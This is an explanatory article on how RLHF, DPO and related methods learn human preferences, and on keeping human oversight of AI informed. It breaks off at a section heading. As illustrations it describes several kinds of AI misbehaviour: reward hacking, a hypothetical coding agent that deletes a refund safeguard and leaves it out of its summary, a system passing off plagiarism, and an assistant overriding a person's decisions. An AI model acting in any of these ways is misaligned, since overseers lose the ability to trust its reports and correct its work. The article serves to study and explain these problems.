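# Learning human preferences robustly and keeping human oversight of AI informed

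## How do AI systems learn what people want, and where do people oversee them?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn to write fluently and acquire most of their knowledge by predicting the next word in very large collections of text. This training does not determine which of the many possible replies to a question a user would find helpful, accurate or safe, so developers add a stage in which people judge the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model towards outputs that people rate more highly. People also judge the finished product, for instance when an engineer reviews AI-written code before it is used. In both cases, the person judging can be mistaken or unable to see what the model did. During training, the algorithm can also infer the wrong preference from a sound judgement.

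The adjusting algorithm usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but there is no such score for a good summary or a tactful refusal. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed non-experts pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. They fitted a reward to the answers and trained the system on it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach complex new behaviours. The method needed so little feedback because, for almost everything the system did, the reward was a prediction of what a person would have preferred.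 Much of the later trouble with the method comes from using these predictions in place of people's actual judgments.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a reward learned from people's judgements. Developers usually start with a model already trained to imitate good answers written by people. These demonstrations are expensive, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

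Developers sample several outputs from the model for the same prompt and ask people to compare them. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model introduced in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI selected these labellers partly for agreement with its researchers' judgements, and reported that roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals and roughly half were between 25 and 34 years old, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023).

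Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The user prefers the longer answer. The dataset records only that choice, so it is unclear whether the correct name, the caution or the length decided it.

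Next comes the reward model, a model that developers train to predict which outputs people prefer. They commonly take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer and attach a new one that produces a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect that number with people's choices they need an assumption about how choices arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

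$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, a labeller has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance of preferring the response with the higher reward is 73% if the rewards differ by 1, and 88% if they differ by 2. Human disagreement therefore sets the unit of reward, so if labellers split 73 to 27 over two responses, the rewards differ by 1.

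Fitting the reward model uses the formula to infer scores from people's choices. The model starts with poor scores. For each recorded comparison, the training program computes the probability that those scores gave to the person's choice, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If one response scores two units above the other, the loss is about 0.13 when the person chose the higher-scoring response and about 2.13 when they chose the lower-scoring one, and the program changes the scores much more in the second case. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best reproduce the choices. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt would change none of these probabilities, so comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. This is one of several limits on what choices can reveal about preferences.

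The developers now have a reward that a computer can calculate quickly, and they use it to train the policy, which is the model viewed as a rule for choosing outputs. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm is often proximal policy optimisation, which keeps each update small.

If developers did this without restraint, they would invite reward hacking, in which a system raises its measured reward by exploiting errors in the measurement without doing the intended task better. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess and can collect that reward by closing its eyes.

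A learned reward has errors too, especially for outputs unlike any that people compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities that the policy assigns to responses have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This objective has an exact solution:

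$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy, in other words, takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Take two answers that the starting model produces equally often, with rewards one unit apart. With $\beta = 1$ the better-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With $\beta = 0.2$ it becomes about 148 times as likely. If the one-unit gap reflects a real difference in quality, the stronger push is welcome. If it reflects a mistake in the reward model, the push amplifies the mistake by the same factor. The penalty cannot tell these cases apart; it only limits how hard the policy leans on the reward, and how much leaning a learned reward can bear is a research question of its own, under the name of overoptimisation.

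Developers usually repeat these steps. They sample from the improved policy, collect new comparisons of its outputs and refit the reward model, so that the human judgements are about outputs more like those the policy currently produces.

### Other ways to supply the training signal

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the human comparisons and drops the separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation, which begins from the exact solution above. Rearranged, that equation expresses the reward in terms of the policy:

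$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels. The formula for the probability of a person's choice then depends only on the policy and the starting model. Developers can therefore fit the policy directly to the comparisons, as they would fit any classifier. In effect, each comparison raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model.

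*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that matched or beat existing forms of RLHF in the paper's experiments with almost no tuning. The paper left open how the resulting policy behaves on unfamiliar inputs and what form overoptimisation takes without an explicit reward model. DPO simplifies training, but it still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and is still affected by mistakes in the comparisons.

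In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI model supplies the preferences or scores instead of a person. In Constitutional AI, a well-known related method, a model critiques its own outputs against a list of written principles, revises the outputs, and learns from the results. This reduces human labelling but makes the model's behaviour depend on the quality of the principles (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). People still express what they want, but earlier and in more general terms, and they have to trust the AI judge to apply those terms to cases that nobody looked at.

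Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judge with an automatic check. A program checks the model's answer to a mathematics problem against the known answer, or runs the model's code against a test suite. Nobody has to judge each output, and the method suits tasks where correctness is easy to define. But a person still chooses the check, and a test suite covers only the faults its author thought to test for.

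### Judging in order to train, and judging in order to decide

All these methods use human judgement, direct or delegated, as a training signal. Human judgement is also needed after training, when someone has to accept or reject a particular piece of work. A long coding task shows how each use can fail.

Suppose a company asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to speed up the part of its software that pays refunds. The agent works for five hours, changes forty files, runs the tests and writes a one-page summary. One change removes a slow step that prevented the system from paying the same refund twice. No test covers that step, and the summary does not mention the removal.

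Suppose first that this run is used for training. A labeller has twenty minutes to compare it with a slower run that kept the safeguard. Both pass the tests and both summaries read well, so the labeller picks the faster one. The code is never used, so nobody loses money. But the choice enters the dataset and shifts the reward slightly towards work of this kind, which also affects how the policy behaves on other tasks. If the mistake was random, thousands of other comparisons will mostly drown it out, but if labellers generally overlook missing safeguards, more comparisons will reinforce it.

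Suppose the agent is already in service and an engineer must decide whether to install its changes. Her decision doesn't alter the model, but if she misses the deleted step, the company starts paying some refunds twice. Her mistake can't average out over a large sample, and knowing that the agent's work is good on the whole helps her little, because she has to judge this piece of it. Unlike the labeller, though, she can ask why a file changed, demand another test, try the new version on a copy of the system, or refuse to install it.

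Invented refunds are one example of this danger, and insecure code is another. Perry and colleagues found in 2022 that people miss security vulnerabilities that AI coding assistants introduce. Casper and colleagues cite this finding and class the problem as a fundamental limit of human feedback, because the evidence may be available in principle while using it takes more research and effort than is practical.

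The two uses also affect each other. A company may train its next model on its engineers' approvals and rejections, in which case the model is also trained to treat any faulty work they approved by mistake as good.

### Scalable oversight and informed oversight

Researchers named two versions of the supervisor's difficulty in 2016. Amodei and colleagues introduced the term "scalable oversight" for cases where the designer knows the right objective, or has some way of evaluating it, but evaluating it takes too much time or money to do often. Their example is a cleaning robot that should satisfy a user who spends several hours inspecting the office. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the designer relies on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. In some cases these signals don't match the real objective. The robot should throw away a stray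 sweet wrapper but put aside a stray phone, and it can ask people whether they have lost anything only occasionally.

Amodei and colleagues proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a way to study the problem. The system receives its true reward in only a small fraction of episodes, but researchers measure its performance on all of them. To do well, it has to learn which easily observed signals predict the true reward, and when they stop doing so. Amodei and colleagues expected this to also discourage a robot from sweeping a mess under the rug, because that would break the link between the user's reaction and the true reward, which the robot needs in order to learn from the reaction.

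The term "scalable oversight" has since widened. In Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), it means supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A larger budget would solve the 2016 problem but would not by itself solve this one, because a supervisor who lacks the skill may still misjudge the work after a week of study. Researchers are therefore interested in giving the supervisor AI help, for example by having two models debate the answer.

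"Informed oversight" starts from the different observation that a supervisor can be smarter than the system and have plenty of time, yet still be unable to judge its work. The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, and an early statement of it is the LessWrong post *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016). In the post, a strong agent B rewards a weaker agent A for an output $y$. The output's true value is $U(y)$, which B can only estimate as $B(y)$. Rewarding A by that estimate is safe if A cannot foresee where it will be wrong. However, A's reasoning in producing the output may include steps B never considered, which could let A foresee B's errors.

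The entry illustrates this with a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions. A solves the whole puzzle but gives B only some of the digits, and B has to determine whether they belong to a complete solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds differ from A's and so don't settle whether A's digits are correct. This can happen even if A is honest and B is skilled, because B lacks information that A had.

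Later the same year, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues made informed oversight one of eight research topics in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Their example is a system that writes novels. Even if it is much less intelligent than its human reader, it may pass off a disguised copy as original, because copying a book is easier than discovering which book was copied. Unlike the problem Amodei and colleagues describe, this one arises because the system is complex and potentially deceptive, even if feedback is easy to obtain. They call for training that leads a system to choose good actions that its overseer can also assess accurately.

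The engineer with the refund software faces both problems. She cannot spend a week checking every change the agent makes, and even a week of reading might not reveal the one fact that matters, which was in plain view when the agent deleted the step. Christiano suggested that a system should produce a report with each action to help the overseer evaluate it. The report could list the books that the novel borrows from, or the safeguards that the agent removed from the refund software. Training would have to reward informative reports even when they lower the action's score. Taylor and colleagues could not settle what such reports should contain in general, since a report designed to expose plagiarism may omit an offence that its designers did not foresee.

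## What can be inferred about preferences from the choices people make?

Even if an evaluator sees and understands everything the system did, and is willing to make any number of comparisons, a developer still has to infer what the evaluator wants from those choices. How much the developer can infer depends on their assumptions about how people choose.

### What unlimited comparisons would reveal

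Take one person who chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule. Let $G(\zeta)$ be the total reward that the person attaches to a course of action $\zeta$, and let $\beta$ measure how closely the person's choices follow those totals. The chance $p$ of preferring $\zeta_1$ to $\zeta_2$ is then the logistic function of $\beta (G(\zeta_1) - G(\zeta_2))$. If the person compares the same pair often enough, the developer learns $p$ exactly and can solve for the difference in value:

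$$G(\zeta_1) - G(\zeta_2) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The equation determines the value of every course of action up to a constant added to all of them, so setting one value to zero fixes the rest. The constant has no effect on which course of action is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved this for tasks with many steps in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, assuming that $\beta$ is known. If $\beta$ is unknown, all the values could also be multiplied by any positive number and still fit the equation.

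The proof works only if people sometimes make mistakes. Someone who always picks the better option reveals only how they rank the options, because they make the same choice whether the gap in value is small or large. Suppose a person ranks a failed project below a cautious plan and the cautious plan below a brilliant success. With failure at 0 and success at 10, the cautious plan could be worth 1 or 9. A bold plan with an even chance of success or failure is worth 5 on average, so a developer who knows only the ranking cannot tell which plan to follow. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the rate of mistakes measures the gap. Skalse and colleagues note that many other patterns of error would not carry this information. Careless labelling, for instance, pushes the frequency of every choice towards 50% and makes large differences in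 value look small.

### Values and mistakes look alike

The derivation worked because it assumed that the observer knows how values lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$.

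Even an observer who could predict a person's every action could not recover the person's reward function $R$, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, since such a planner also exists for the larger set of observations.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are among the simplest that fit it. The person might want nothing and act by reflex, or want exactly what they do at each moment and always get it, or want the opposite and always fail. Each explanation takes barely more words than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account has to add much more, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what this person will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what they will pay for wine. Scientists often prefer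 the simplest explanation that fits, but here that preference probably counts against the realistic account. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conclusion but do not prove it.

For any reward and planner, there is provably another pair of about the same complexity in which both are reversed. In the Bradley-Terry formula, for example, changing the sign of $\beta$ and of every $G$ leaves $p$ the same. A labeller who usually picks the answer they consider better therefore leaves the same data as one who holds the opposite values and usually picks the answer they consider worse.

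A developer can reasonably assume that labellers who are asked for the better answer try to choose it, but milder errors are harder to rule out. If labellers favour long answers, they may value detail or they may be mistaking length for care, and their comparisons are the same either way. A developer who trains on these comparisons without adjusting them is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the labellers value detail.

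Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs "normative assumptions", which are claims about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. People routinely make them about each other, and often agree on who is acting against their own interests. The Bradley-Terry rule is one such assumption. Another is that people have a specific bias, such as giving too much weight to the near future. The developer then estimates the strength of that bias along with the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the three most common models of behaviour in the field leave out known ways that people discount the future and respond to risk.

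A third approach is to watch people on tasks where the reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such tasks to learn how behaviour relates to reward, then applying that relation where the reward is unknown. An earlier study it cites estimated drivers' skill by assuming that hitting obstacles is bad. For the labellers who favour length, a developer could include pairs in which the longer answer is known to be worse and count how often they choose it. The approach works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes on the known tasks as on the others.

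### Fitting one reward to people who disagree

The discussion so far has assumed one person, but RLHF usually pools comparisons from many people and fits a single reward to them. Suppose that 60% of raters slightly prefer response A, valuing A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40% strongly prefer B, valuing B at 10 and A at 0. The average utility is 0.6 for A and 4 for B. But if every rater picks their favourite, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it higher.

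This partly depends on how reliably people choose. If the raters follow the Bradley-Terry rule with $\beta = 1$, the 60% group often picks B because its preference for A is weak. A's share of the choices then falls to 44%, and B gets the higher score. If A's value to the larger group rises from 1 to 3, A wins again, although B is still better on average.

| Value of A to the 60%, of B to the 40% | How raters choose | Share choosing A | Fitted reward, A minus B | Average utility, A minus B |
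|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | Always their favourite | 60% | +0.41 | −3.4 |
| 1 and 10 | Bradley-Terry | 44% | −0.25 | −3.4 |
| 3 and 10 | Bradley-Terry | 57% | +0.29 | −2.2 |

Under the Bradley-Terry rule, choices barely distinguish a strong preference from an even stronger one. Someone whose utilities for two options differ by 3 already picks their favourite 95% of the time, so a difference of 10 raises that figure only slightly. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, as a result, the fitted reward in a simplified case with linear utilities is a weighted average of people's utilities that gives the least weight to the people with the strongest preferences.

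*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what the pooled reward represents in general. It defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not given to the reward model, including who the rater is. In its example, a chatbot advises American school students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly pleases the majority but may leave poorer students without a way to attend college.

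Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted in the standard way ranks responses by their Borda count, which is how often each one wins on average against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and that all pairs are compared equally often. With two responses, this is a majority vote, but with three it can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of raters rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A. A gets 60% of the votes against both B and C, so its average is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore scores B higher than A, even though most raters prefer A. If C is removed from the comparisons, A scores higher. A response's score thus depends partly on which other responses the developer happened to sample.

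Borda counting also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% claim to like C better than B, B's average drops to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins.

More comparisons of the same kind do not solve the problem. In the first row of the table, suppose B were worth 1 to the smaller group instead of 10. Every rater would make the same choices, but A would now have the higher average utility, 0.6 against 0.4. No method that uses only these choices can be right in both cases, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

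They propose that the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide spread signals hidden disagreement. They tested this on a dataset in which half of the comparisons reward helpfulness and half reward harmlessness, with no labels to show the model which was which. The response explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness half alone and 77% on the harmlessness half alone, but only 53% on the combined data.

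They then looked at jailbreaks, prompts written to draw a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. That fell to 13.4% for one of the distributional models when they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution. Its accuracy in predicting which harmless answer people found more helpful was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model. The cautious scoring accounted for the improvement on jailbreaks, since the same model scored by its average preferred the harmful answer for 32.1% of prompts, more than the standard model did. The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them. And because a distribution fitted to bare choices cannot recover how strongly people feel, developers can use it to see that raters disagree but still have to decide what to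 do about it.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility pooling can cost when each rater follows the Bradley-Terry rule. If the same known person answered many questions, the developer could recover that person's utilities and average them with everyone else's. With one comparison from each anonymous person, this is impossible. Gölz and colleagues scale utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and define "distortion" as the best achievable average utility divided by the average that a method achieves in the worst case. No method can get it below

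$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At $\beta = 5$, where people pick their favourite over their least favourite 99% of the time, the bound is about 2.5. For large $\beta$, RLHF can do about twice as badly, and far worse when training limits how far the model can drift from where it started. Nash learning from human feedback reaches the bound. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix would beat in head-to-head votes.

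A system that knows something about its users can also give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extended the Nash approach to many overlapping groups at once. They simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees, then measured distortion for the worst-served group. It was 1.28 with a single policy for everyone and 1.08 with their method. Both losses are much smaller than the theoretical limit, though choosing among four coffees is a mild test of disagreement.

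### Evidence beyond a bare choice

If comparisons don't show how strongly people feel, developers can try to find out directly. They need this information even when choosing a model for one person. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) considers two models, each better than the other on one of two prompts. Say that one gives the better medical advice and the other writes the better limerick. Someone who cares mostly about health and someone who cares mostly about verse can agree on which answer is better for each prompt and still want different models. Their comparisons are identical, so no method that uses only comparisons can choose the right model for each of them.

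Asking for ratings would show how strongly people prefer an option, which their choices alone do not. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression on true utilities recovers their average even with hidden context. But people use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 10. Decision time is a less direct clue to the strength of a preference, as people tend to choose faster when they feel strongly. *ResponseRank* (2025) and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) use decision times to learn more from each comparison. These times are noisy, because a long answer also takes longer to read.

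Behaviour outside a labelling task is evidence as well. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats many kinds of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$, where each option corresponds to some behaviour $\psi(c)$ of the system:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

The set of options has two members for a comparison and contains everything the person could have done for a demonstration. When someone pushes a robot's arm away from a glass, the formula treats the push as a choice among all the pushes the person could have given, and compares the movements that would have resulted.

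Skalse and colleagues proved that two sources of data with different blind spots always reveal more together than either does alone. They also found that most sources have similar blind spots as long as the environment stays the same. For example, demonstrations can be enough to find the best policy for the environment where people gave them, but leave the reward almost unconstrained in environments where actions have different effects. Watching people in several environments helps, and the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that sufficiently varied environments guarantee a reward that carries over to new ones, even if its exact values stay unknown. These results all assume a known planner.

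### Keeping several answers open, and asking

When the evidence fits several rewards, a system can take a Bayesian approach, giving each candidate reward a probability and updating the probabilities after each choice. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies an assistant that recommends flights and has to infer the user's preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price.

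A simpler version has two types of traveller. The cheap flight is worth 2 more than the fast flight to a thrifty traveller, and 1 less to a hurried one. The assistant initially considers the two types equally likely. Under the Bradley-Terry rule with $\beta = 1$, a thrifty traveller picks the cheap flight 88% of the time and a hurried one 27% of the time. After seeing the traveller choose the cheap flight once, the assistant should assign a probability of $0.88/(0.88+0.27)$, or 77%, to the traveller being thrifty. After a second such choice, the probability rises to 91%.

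Developers can use this uncertainty to decide what to ask people. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) estimates it for only the last layer of a reward model, about 512 parameters, and uses it to choose the next comparisons. A system can also hedge by choosing behaviour that does tolerably well under all the rewards that remain plausible. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) describes methods for this and for asking for help when the system is too unsure to act.

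This uncertainty comes from having too little data, and it shrinks as data accumulate. More data does not remove disagreement between raters or correct a wrong assumption about how people choose. If the travellers picked the cheap flight only because it was at the top of the list, more data would make the assistant more confident in the mistaken conclusion that they chose it for its price.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The robot does best by finding out what the person wants, so it treats whatever the person does as evidence. The person also has a reason to act in ways that show the robot what they want.

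The assistant can calculate whether to ask the traveller which flight they prefer. After one observed choice, booking the cheap flight is worth $0.77 \times 2 - 0.23 \times 1 = 1.31$ on average, where the fast flight counts as 0. If the assistant asks and gets a truthful answer, it books the right flight for either traveller, which is worth $0.77 \times 2 = 1.54$ on average. Asking therefore gains 0.23, so the assistant should ask if the harm from interrupting the traveller is less than that. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to a household robot. The robot samples possible preferences and has a language model play a user who holds them, to predict how that user would answer a question. It then works out how much better it could do the task with the answer.

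Realistic assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. Early studies had around ten or fewer possible reward parameters, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies a Minecraft-like building task with about $10^{400}$ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods that approach 63% of the best achievable reward in repeated games. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

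When a robot assists several people, they may no longer all share the same reward. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that people who disagree may mislead the robot to sway its decisions, much like the raters who pretended to prefer C. They studied games in which people reveal what they want by acting on it. A misleading choice then has worse consequences for the person who makes it, which can weaken the incentive to mislead.

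Even an assistant that serves one person and shares that person's goals may not leave them in charge. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that if the assistant concludes that the person pursues those goals badly, it can raise the expected reward by taking decisions away from them. Armstrong and Mindermann's formalism has no term for a person's interest in deciding for themselves.

### Are preferences the right target?

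All these methods assume that people have preferences for the system to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes this and argues that preferences are a poor stand-in for what people value, even if a system could learn them perfectly.

Part of the objection is that people often make up their preferences on the spot. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. In another, by Schuman and Ludwig, people judged their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. An assistant that asks a person before it acts may therefore help create the preference that the person reports.

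Preferences also change, and the system itself may change them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current training methods for treating preferences as uniform and static. Developers can partly address this by collecting new comparisons. But if a system can make people easier to please, doing so will look like success in the new comparisons. The comparisons also cannot determine whether the earlier or the later preferences should have guided the system.

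People also want some things that are bad for them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) notes that companies have learned to exploit people while claiming to serve their preferences, and it reviews the usual replies. Economists distinguish the preferences people reveal from those they would endorse, or set aside choices made under addiction. Philosophers propose "laundered" preferences, corrected for bias, or give priority to what people want themselves to want. These replies handle easy cases well, since few people would defend a price they had based on their own social security number. But the paper argues that each reply relies on a judgement about what is good for people that comes from outside their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann reached much the same conclusion mathematically, because telling a bias from a value requires an assumption that behaviour does not contain.

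Another difficulty is that a reward model gives every answer a single score, even when a rater cannot compare the answers. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that representing goals by a reward requires people to be able to rank any two outcomes. Suppose a rater cannot decide between a kind answer and a frank one. If the rater thought the two were equally good, they should prefer a slightly kinder version of the first to the frank one. Often they don't, which suggests that they have no common scale for kindness and frankness.

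*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes aligning AI systems with standards that suit their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate those standards. A system could then refuse what a user wants, as a good doctor sometimes does. The proposal would still require combining conflicting views, because the negotiators will disagree too, and someone still has to judge whether a particular answer meets the standard. Current practice already relies partly on a standard. Raters follow a developer's instructions, and OpenAI chose its InstructGPT labellers partly for their agreement with its own researchers, so their comparisons reflect the company's standard as well as their own taste.

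## How can a learned reward withstand wrong labels and hard optimisation?

Even after a developer has decided what counts as a good answer, raters mislabel some comparisons because they misread an answer, lose concentration or click on the wrong one. The reward model also makes errors, mostly about outputs that nobody compared, and training moves the policy towards those outputs. Statistical corrections can undo much of the damage from wrong labels if the mistakes follow a known pattern. The reward model's own errors are harder to deal with, because it can do well on every available test and still fail once a policy is trained against it.

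### What random mistakes do to a reward

Take two answers whose rewards differ by 2. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, raters prefer the better one 88% of the time. Suppose that a fault in the labelling software then reverses 20% of the labels at random. The better answer wins if the rater preferred it and the fault left the label alone, or if the rater preferred the other answer and the fault reversed the label:

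$$0.8 \times 0.8808 + 0.2 \times 0.1192 = 0.7285$$

The Bradley-Terry formula turns a share of 72.85% into a reward difference of $\log(0.7285/0.2715)$, or about 0.99. The fault has halved the difference.

The better answer still scores higher as long as the fault reverses fewer than half of the labels. But large differences shrink more than small ones. A true difference of 1 becomes 0.57, and a true difference of 5 becomes 1.36. No learned difference can exceed 1.39, because at least 20% of the labels always favour the worse answer. A slightly better answer and a vastly better one therefore get similar scores, which matters when a policy has to trade off a likely small improvement against a small chance of disaster.

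The shrunken differences are also inconsistent. Suppose A is better than B by 2, and B is better than C by 2. The differences implied by the labels for A against B and B against C add up to 1.97, but the labels for A against C imply a difference of 1.32. No set of scores fits both, so the fitted scores depend on how often raters saw each pair.

A developer who knows the flip rate $\varepsilon$ can include it in the model. If $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability of the recorded choice, the chance of seeing that label after the flips is $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$, and the corrected loss is

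$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big]$$

In the example, the fit must now satisfy $0.2 + 0.6p = 0.7285$, which gives $p = 0.881$ and restores the difference of 2. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Human Preferences Flip* that, with the right flip rates, minimising this loss over the flipped data gives the same reward as minimising the ordinary loss over clean data.

The correction discounts labels that clash badly with the rest. Each comparison pulls on the scores with a strength between 0 and 1. Suppose the current scores favour A over B by 5, but one label favours B. Under the ordinary loss, this label pulls with a strength of 0.99. Under the corrected loss with $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the strength is only 0.02, because the label is much more likely to have been flipped than to be correct.

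Overestimating the flip rate does more harm than underestimating it. If the developer assumes 10% in the example, the estimated difference is 1.30, which is still better than no correction. Assuming 25% gives 3.10. Assuming 30% gives no finite estimate, because with that many flips no answer could win more than 70% of its comparisons, and this one won 73%.

Enough data can make random flips fairly harmless even without a correction. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study a simplified setting in which the prompts form two clusters, each with its own preferred response. If the clusters are far enough apart, the error on new examples stays near zero for flip rates up to

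$$\frac{1}{2} - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\gamma$ measures how tightly each cluster holds together. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 comparisons brings the tolerable rate about eight times closer to 50%. When the clusters overlap, the same accuracy takes far more data. Real training can be much more fragile than this. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Gao, Alon and Metzler in which a 10% rise in the flip rate could cut a model's win rate by 30%.

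### How many labels are wrong?

Researchers studying noisy preferences often repeat, on weak evidence, that 20 to 40% of labels are wrong. Im and Li, for instance, write that HH-RLHF, a popular dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, contains "more than 25%" noise, but they take this from two other papers and do not explain how anyone decided which labels were wrong. Experiments that deliberately reverse 20 to 40% of labels show what would happen at those rates, but they are no evidence that real datasets have them.

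Nobody has a list of the correct preferences, so researchers can only compare a label with another judgement, and disagreement is a poor measure of error. If two raters each made random mistakes on 20% of pairs, they would disagree on 32% of all pairs. But two raters who follow the Bradley-Terry rule, with no flipped labels, disagree 39% of the time about a pair whose rewards differ by 1. The ordinary loss already allows for that variation. A developer who also entered it as a flip rate would correct for it twice and exaggerate the differences between answers.

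### Mistakes that depend on the answers

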